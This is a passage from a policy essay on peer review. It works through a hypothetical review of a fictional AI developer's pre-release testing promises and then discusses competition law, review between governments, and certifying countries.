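Everyone knew about the American pause on foreign-bribery cases, so the condition reduces to *g* < *c*. The other members, who depended on American markets, could not make *c* large enough.

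Terman and Voeten expected this kind of dependence to give the stronger partner influence over the weaker one. A country that sells arms can threaten to stop selling them, while its customer has less to threaten it with. Their result for arms sellers is consistent with this, but they did not test whether sellers ignore criticism from their customers.

Powerful members can also receive softer reports, as Lehtonen observed at the OECD, so they may face both a lower *h* and a smaller loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *d* is 0.5 for everyone and the gain from a breach is 50. A small country with an *h* of 0.9 and a loss of 200 has an expected loss of 90, so it keeps its promise. A large country with an *h* of 0.6 and a loss of 80 has an expected loss of 24, which is less than the gain, so it breaks the same promise despite the same kind of visit.

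Besides money and trade, reputation can be a source of influence. *Harder governance built on soft foundations* attributes much of the OECD's influence to officials' fear of losing face in front of like-minded peers. That fear can restrain even a powerful country as long as its government shares the group's aims. American agencies publicized the bribery group's praise in 2020, but the group's disapproval mattered much less to the government of 2025.

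### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats its terms as independent, but they can affect each other. In the first example, raising the loss from 200 to 300 should be enough to make the company keep its promise. But if the larger penalty made staff less open with reviewers and detection fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the expected cost would be 0.3 × 0.8 × 300 = 72, below the original 80. This is the serious version of Comley's and Lehtonen's worry about penalties. It supports giving reviewers a right to see records, so that they depend less on people's willingness to talk.

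Exposure can also help the exposed party. *Who Reads Criticism Matters* describes how foreign criticism may lead the public to press its government to comply, or may produce a backlash that makes compliance less likely. In a later book, according to UChicago News' *Why shaming other countries often backfires*, Terman argues that shaming is most common where it is least likely to work and can often make abuses worse. In such cases *c* may be negative, and better detection would make things worse. This evidence concerns governments and national pride. Customers probably feel less loyalty to an AI company than citizens feel to their country, though a government might defend its country's companies against foreign critics.

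The formula also counts a promise that a company has weakened as kept, and it doesn't account for parties that fail to comply because they lack staff. Its probabilities and losses should be the ones a party expects, which may differ from the actual ones, as with the FATF's grey list.

### How well supported are the patterns?

The best-supported pattern is that reviews change what parties write and promise more than what they do. The FATF's grades, the bribery group's enforcement figures and the record of the OECD's complaint offices all suggest this. Barrett and Dannenberg found something similar in a controlled experiment, where no treaty or scandal could affect the result.

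Reviews probably also work better when someone outside them can impose a penalty. Britain's bribery law and the changes at Peach Bottom are the best examples, but both also followed a scandal, so the effect of the penalty can't be separated from the effect of the scandal. The dispute over the FATF's lists is also unresolved.

Several kinds of evidence suggest that reviewers are lenient with parties they need. Lehtonen observed this at the OECD, the bribery group asked less of the United States than of Norway in March 2025, and METR admitted that its relationship with OpenAI affected its judgement. The only large-scale measurement is the UN data, which concern friendship more than power.

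Participants tend to think well of peer reviews, including the policymakers interviewed for the OECD's own evaluation of its Economic Surveys. Their opinions are useful evidence about learning, which is hard to observe any other way, but weak evidence about whether anyone kept their commitments.

Other lessons each rest mainly on a single case. The evidence that secret grades can influence companies comes from INPO, and the clearest example of reviewers sharing an industry's blind spot is Davis-Besse. OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exchange is the only example of rival AI companies publishing critical test results about each other. The claim that penalties make people less candid rests mostly on the judgement of experienced insiders.

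## A peer review of frontier AI commitments, worked through

Suppose six frontier developers, including a fictional company called Calder, agree to review one another. They borrow consensus minus one from the OECD's bribery group, workplace visits from INPO and dated action plans from the FATF. Calder's first review, in 2027, covers only its promise to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release.

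### Turning a vague promise into a checkable one

Calder promises in its safety framework to "test models for dangerous capabilities before release, as appropriate". Nobody could show that Calder had broken this promise, because it doesn't specify the tests, the version of the model or who decides what is appropriate. The group therefore has each member rewrite its promises as statements that are plainly true or false. Homewood and colleagues suggest a similar step for reviews by hired outsiders. The company under review lists the outcomes its framework should produce and the controls meant to achieve each one, such as a threat review every quarter, and the reviewer marks each control as implemented or not.

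On 11 January 2027, Calder files this version:

| Original words | Checkable version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "test models" | Test the exact version that customers will use | Identifying codes of the tested and released files |
| "for dangerous capabilities" | Run three named sets of tests, on biology, hacking and automating AI research | Time-stamped test logs |
| "before release" | Give the release committee written results at least five working days before launch | Committee papers and the times they were sent |
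| "as appropriate" | If a score passes a published threshold, hold the model back until named safeguards have passed their own tests | Scores, thresholds and safeguard tests |

Calder could still choose easy tests, so the group must also check whether each framework is good enough, which Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review. The group could start by requiring every member to adopt any commitment that at least two members have already published.

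The scheme also needs a rule against backsliding. A member may weaken a statement only with 90 days' notice, and the old wording still applies to any model already in training. A company could still change its mind, but it couldn't drop a promise as soon as it became inconvenient.

### Choosing examiners and opening the records

The review team has two people from other member companies, two from a permanent secretariat and two from an independent evaluator. Calder would never let a competitor read its training records, so the secretariat and the evaluator examine the raw files. The peers from other companies question Calder's engineers about their methods and judge whether the answers make sense. This arrangement makes less use of the peers' expertise but gives the team much better evidence.

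Calder launches its new model on Wednesday 3 March. Five days later, the team asks for:

- a list of all the versions of the model trained since January, with their identifying codes
- logs of all three sets of tests, including abandoned runs
- everything the release committee received, with times
- staff messages about the launch from 15 February to 3 March
- the names of everyone who worked on the tests

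The team chooses eight people from the last list to interview rather than letting Calder choose them, because a company's own selection can leave things out, as METR found with the first transcripts it got from OpenAI.

The team visits from 15 to 18 March and holds the interviews without managers present. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves because they fear retaliation or want to protect their pay. Some may worry that a written record of a known risk could help prove negligence in court. Anonymous surveys can reduce the fear of retaliation. Calder also tells its staff in writing, before the visit, what they may discuss, which should prevent a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissed researchers.

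### A finding of partial compliance

Calder kept its promise on the biology tests. It ran them on the final version, and the committee had the results on 22 February. The tests on automating AI research also used the final version, but the committee got the written results only two days before launch.

The serious problem is that Calder finished the hacking tests on 5 February, then trained the model for another 11 days without repeating them. The secretariat notices because the identifying code in the test log doesn't match the released file. Calder had told the public that it "completed all planned tests before release", which was literally true, and reviewers relying on a questionnaire would have accepted it.

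An engineer tells the team that colleagues asked to repeat the tests, but a manager thought the extra training was too minor to matter. One of the peer examiners, who has trained similar models, disagrees because the extra training was on programming tasks. Such training could also make a model better at hacking, which a generalist auditor might not have known.

The team proposes the grade "partially compliant", from one of the scales that Homewood and colleagues describe. To stop companies from settling for this grade year after year, the group treats a repeat of the same failure as non-compliance. On 18 March, the team also asks Calder to repeat the hacking tests by 1 April, because customers are already using the model.

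### Correcting the report without blocking it

Calder receives the draft on 2 April and has two weeks to correct factual errors. Calder proves that the committee's chair heard the AI-research results by phone on 26 February. The team adds the call to the report but keeps the finding, because Calder had promised written results five working days before launch.

Requests to remove secrets go to a lawyer at the secretariat who had no part in the findings. The lawyer lets Calder remove details of its training method, but not the dates or the fact that it did not repeat a test. The report marks every removal and gives the type of information removed.

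On 26 April, the other five members vote on the report. Under strict consensus minus one, a single ally of Calder could block it, so the group requires only four of the five votes. The group publishes the report on 3 May with Calder's objections attached. In the report, it asks Calder to make it technically impossible to release an untested version and to submit a follow-up report by 2 August.

### If Calder repairs the problem

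Calder repeats the hacking tests by the deadline. The model's score has risen from 31% to 44%, still below the 50% threshold. The launch was therefore within Calder's own limits, but Calder didn't know that at the time.

In its follow-up report, Calder describes new release software that rejects any model without a full set of matching test results. The examiners submit a dummy model with one result missing, and the software blocks it. They also check the records of a smaller model that Calder launched in July and find all three sets of tests in order. The group changes the grade to compliant.

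### If Calder refuses

In the other ending, Calder declines to repeat the tests and sends no follow-up report. The group then escalates:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 August | The secretariat writes to Calder's independent directors |
| 13 September | The group requests a second visit, which Calder refuses |
| 4 October | The group publishes a grade of "non-compliant" and explains that Calder refused to provide evidence |
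| 1 November | The group suspends Calder's vote but continues to publish what it can check from outside |

Expelling Calder would only free it from scrutiny. Calder could still choose to leave, so members should sign a contract that requires them to accept reviews for a year after they give notice of leaving. A court could enforce the contract without a treaty.

The group can publish the facts and let each customer decide whether to keep buying from Calder. It should not tell customers to stop, because competitors who organise a boycott of a rival may break competition law. A hospital chain's contract might let it leave a supplier graded non-compliant. An insurer might raise Calder's premium, and a state attorney general might ask whether the statement about "all planned tests" misled the public.

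If none of them acts, Calder has lost very little. The review made detection likely and publication honest, but the condition for keeping the promise is still unmet, because Calder gains more by refusing than it loses from exposure.

### Keeping up with new models

Even the successful review has a flaw, because its report came out two months after launch, when the model might already have helped a criminal. Government reviews are far slower. AMLP Forum's *FATF's fifth round procedures introduce a risk based time sensitive evaluation cycle* describes a six-year cycle, while AI companies release new models every few months.

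The group could add a short check before each launch, in which secretariat staff confirm that the test records exist and match the model. This would have caught the missing hacking tests in time. Homewood and colleagues also point out that staff tend to behave better when they expect a review, so linking reviews to releases would improve behavior when it matters most. They still prefer annual reviews, partly because a company with many models could find a review at every release too burdensome. Short checks at each launch and one full review a year would be a reasonable compromise.

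The workload looks manageable. Suppose each of the six companies launches four models a year, and each check takes three people one week. The checks would take 72 person-weeks a year. If four specialists spend eight weeks on each company's annual review, the reviews would add 192. The total is 264 person-weeks, or about six full-time jobs, plus the peers' time. Finding six people with the right skills would probably be harder than paying them.

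Checking a model only before its public launch is also too late for some risks, since a company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. The group could require the same check before more than, say, 100 employees get access.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 in which third parties were to blame. They propose the fairly ordinary remedies of special reading rooms, escorts, and a log of every file a reviewer opens. Calder's reviewers could work only on Calder's computers and could take away only notes that a security officer had checked.

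Reports could also help attackers, since a list of the questions a model answered correctly might serve as a guide to building a weapon. The public report should therefore include whether the tests took place and whether the score passed the threshold, but not the questions and answers. Government testing institutes could receive a confidential annex.

If the reviewers find a security hole, Calder should have perhaps 90 days to fix it before they publish it. They can report a missed test immediately, without explaining how to exploit the model.

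### Competition law

American law bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or limit output, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks that joint testing and sharing incident reports would probably survive a legal challenge, but that uncertainty may still deter companies from trying them.

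An agreement to pause development is much riskier because it limits output. Felstead sees a similar danger in a scheme where companies share an auditor and all promise to pause if one company's model fails. In Calder's review, a failed test holds back only Calder's own model. The shared minimum standards need more care because they could slow every member's releases. The group should therefore be able to show that each standard serves a safety purpose.

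The reviewers must also avoid passing on commercial information. The pre-launch check reveals a release date, which competitors could use to plan their own launches, so only the secretariat should see that date. The files should not contain prices or customer lists.

To reduce the legal risk, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how it would probably respond to a proposed arrangement. They can also register joint research under a 1993 law. That law requires courts to weigh the research's benefits, and it limits damages to the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. However, it does not protect agreements to restrict the sale of products, and a favorable letter does not stop private companies from suing. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that developers already have more room for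 joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

That debate has mostly been about a much bigger request. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow development together. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies wanted to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) likewise call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

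Narrower proposals exist. A Senate bill would protect developers that work together in good faith "exclusively to address a covered AI-security risk", according to a summary from Senator Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). They could still be sued, but they would have a defence in court. The word "exclusively" could be a problem for a peer review, which would check ordinary promises, such as publishing a report on time, as well as security. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would go further and exempt some coordinated delays.

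A review like Calder's probably does not need an antitrust exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts considered whether companies should get special protection if they agreed to slow or coordinate releases. Hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption, but the most common view was that agency guidance would help. A review that leaves each company to decide on its own releases involves less coordination, so a business review letter may well be enough.

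### Six companies judging each other

Mutual leniency is harder to fix because the group has only six members. If two companies examine each member every year, the group has to make 12 assignments a year, but six companies form only 15 pairs. Even if no two companies examine each other in the first year, that year's assignments use 12 of the pairs, so at least nine of the next year's 12 must involve a pair that has already met. Companies then either examine their former examiners, who may expect a favour returned, or keep the same examiners and grow comfortable with them.

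Rotation therefore cannot do much, and the group needs outsiders. The secretariat should write the first draft, and the evaluator should be able to publish a dissent if the members soften it. The group could also copy the FATF, which checks its reports for quality and consistency between adoption and publication. People from outside the AI industry should do this check. They could compare Calder's report with earlier ones and ask why the same failure got a better grade this time.

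To protect these outside examiners from pressure, members should fund them several years in advance, and no single company should be able to remove one or cut the budget after a bad report.

### What governments could verify about each other

Governments could review one another in much the same way if they first made promises such as "support safety research" more specific. How much they could verify would depend on the subject.

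| Subject | Evidence | How well peers could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | Published texts, inspections and fines | Very well |
| Capacity of the testing institute | Staff, computing power, access to models, a practical exercise | Well |
| Action on reported incidents | A random sample of reports and what officials did about each | Well, but not for incidents that nobody reported |
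| Secret or military projects | Whatever the government decides to disclose | Hardly at all |

The practical exercise would be the most informative part. Reviewers could give every institute a week to find a dangerous ability deliberately hidden in the same model. INPO's simulated emergencies serve a similar purpose. An institute with 200 employees might still fail, and its staff count would not reveal that weakness.

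To assess incident reporting, reviewers could pick ten reports at random and check the files for when each one arrived, who read it, whether anyone contacted the company and whether the company fixed the fault. A government that has a good reporting law but leaves many reports unread should get a good grade for technical compliance and a bad one for effectiveness.

Reviewers should not grade secret defence and national security projects, and should say so prominently. Otherwise a government could point to an excellent report on its civilian work while running a reckless military project. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security because governments often regulate them through unpublished rules, so outsiders cannot tell a secret rule from a missing one. The European Union's AI Act also exempts systems made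 exclusively for military purposes.

### Which governments should belong

The OECD has the most experience with peer review, but China is not a member. A review without China would leave out American developers' main competitor and give them an easy excuse to ignore it. China and the United States both belong to the FATF, so both governments already accept peer review on a sensitive subject. The FATF also shows that such a body can start small and without a treaty.

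If China were a member, the American and Chinese governments would each suspect the other of using visits to learn secrets, and they would probably share less than close allies would. Members could address this with two levels of review. All of them would accept a basic review of laws, institutes and incident handling, and groups of allies could go further by exchanging test methods or examining each other's security. The basic review would have to start without complete trust between rivals, because they would never reach it.

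### Certifying countries

A review of governments would still need some consequence for failure. The most developed proposal is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which calls for an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies. The organization would check whether a country had adopted agreed safety standards and could enforce them, and would probably look at results as well as laws, as the FATF does.

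The penalties would come from trade. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. To earn a certificate, a country might have to write these bans into its own law. That would address a common weakness of international agreements, where each government would rather leave punishing a violator to someone else. With the bans already in law, the punishment would be automatic unless a government acted to stop it.

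Each country would license its own developers and large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with models trained using more than 10²⁴ calculations and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips, though they expect the model threshold to change as algorithms improve. Domestic regulators would inspect the companies, so international staff would see fewer secrets. Small countries could ask the organisation to do the monitoring for them.

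Trager and colleagues discuss several objections to their own proposal. Writing good standards may require knowledge that leading companies want to keep secret. The great powers share fewer interests on AI than on nuclear weapons, which none of them wants to see spread. If a large market left, others might follow until the system collapsed. The proposal also covers only civilian AI.

The trade ban may be even harder to apply than they suggest, though they accept that software is more difficult to control than physical goods. AI now writes so much of the world's software that a customs officer could hardly tell whether a car or a washing machine contained code from an uncertified country's model. Controls on chips are more practical because chips are physical objects and few companies make the best ones.

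The precedents are also weaker than they look. Trager and colleagues model their scheme on the civil aviation and shipping bodies and the FATF, and argue that national laws could enforce it without a treaty giving the organisation special powers. But the aviation and shipping bodies rest on treaties. The FATF doesn't, but it has been much better at getting countries to pass laws than at making those laws work.

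Trade law is probably not an insurmountable obstacle. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that existing agreements allow restrictions to protect life, health or essential security, as long as the restrictions are not a disguised way of favouring domestic companies. They add that it is debatable whether those agreements cover AI.

Some more recent proposals would be easier to start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a permanent secretariat for the international AI summits, which would follow up with companies on their safety commitments. The secretariat could begin by checking whether companies had published the documents they promised, and whether they had notified the authorities and given outside assessors access before a release. These checks would have exposed the missing Seoul frameworks within days. The paper assumes that a new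 generation of frontier models arrives every one to two years, an interval that now looks too long. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) instead recommends a conditional treaty, which could create stronger duties but would need governments to agree on much more.

### Where the design needs outside help

The companies could start most of this themselves, but some steps depend on people outside the group.

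| Step | Can the group do it alone? | Who else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on checkable promises | Yes, with some legal risk | Competition authorities |
| Give reviewers access | Yes, under a contract | Legislators, who could also cover companies that never joined |
| Protect staff who speak to reviewers | Partly | Legislators and courts |
| Make refusal expensive | No | Buyers, insurers and prosecutors |
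| Stop a dangerous release | No | A domestic regulator |
| Penalise a government that refuses review | Only by publishing its refusal | Other countries, through trade rules |

Buyers could act first, because a large customer can add a clause to its next contract without waiting for anyone. Governments are large customers too, and could require a recent review from any company that wants to sell them a frontier model. But this works only if another supplier has a better grade.

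Insurers would need more help. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) stresses that even in nuclear power, where INPO's grades affect premiums, the regulator's power to revoke licences matters when a company will not change. An AI company that disliked its premium could simply go without cover unless a law required it. Insurers also care mainly about the losses they would have to pay, and the worst AI disasters could cost far more than any policy covers.

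Only a government could stop Calder from launching an untested model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would set up a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If it passed, the regulator could ask for the results of the group's pre-launch check and refuse approval until Calder had repeated its hacking tests.
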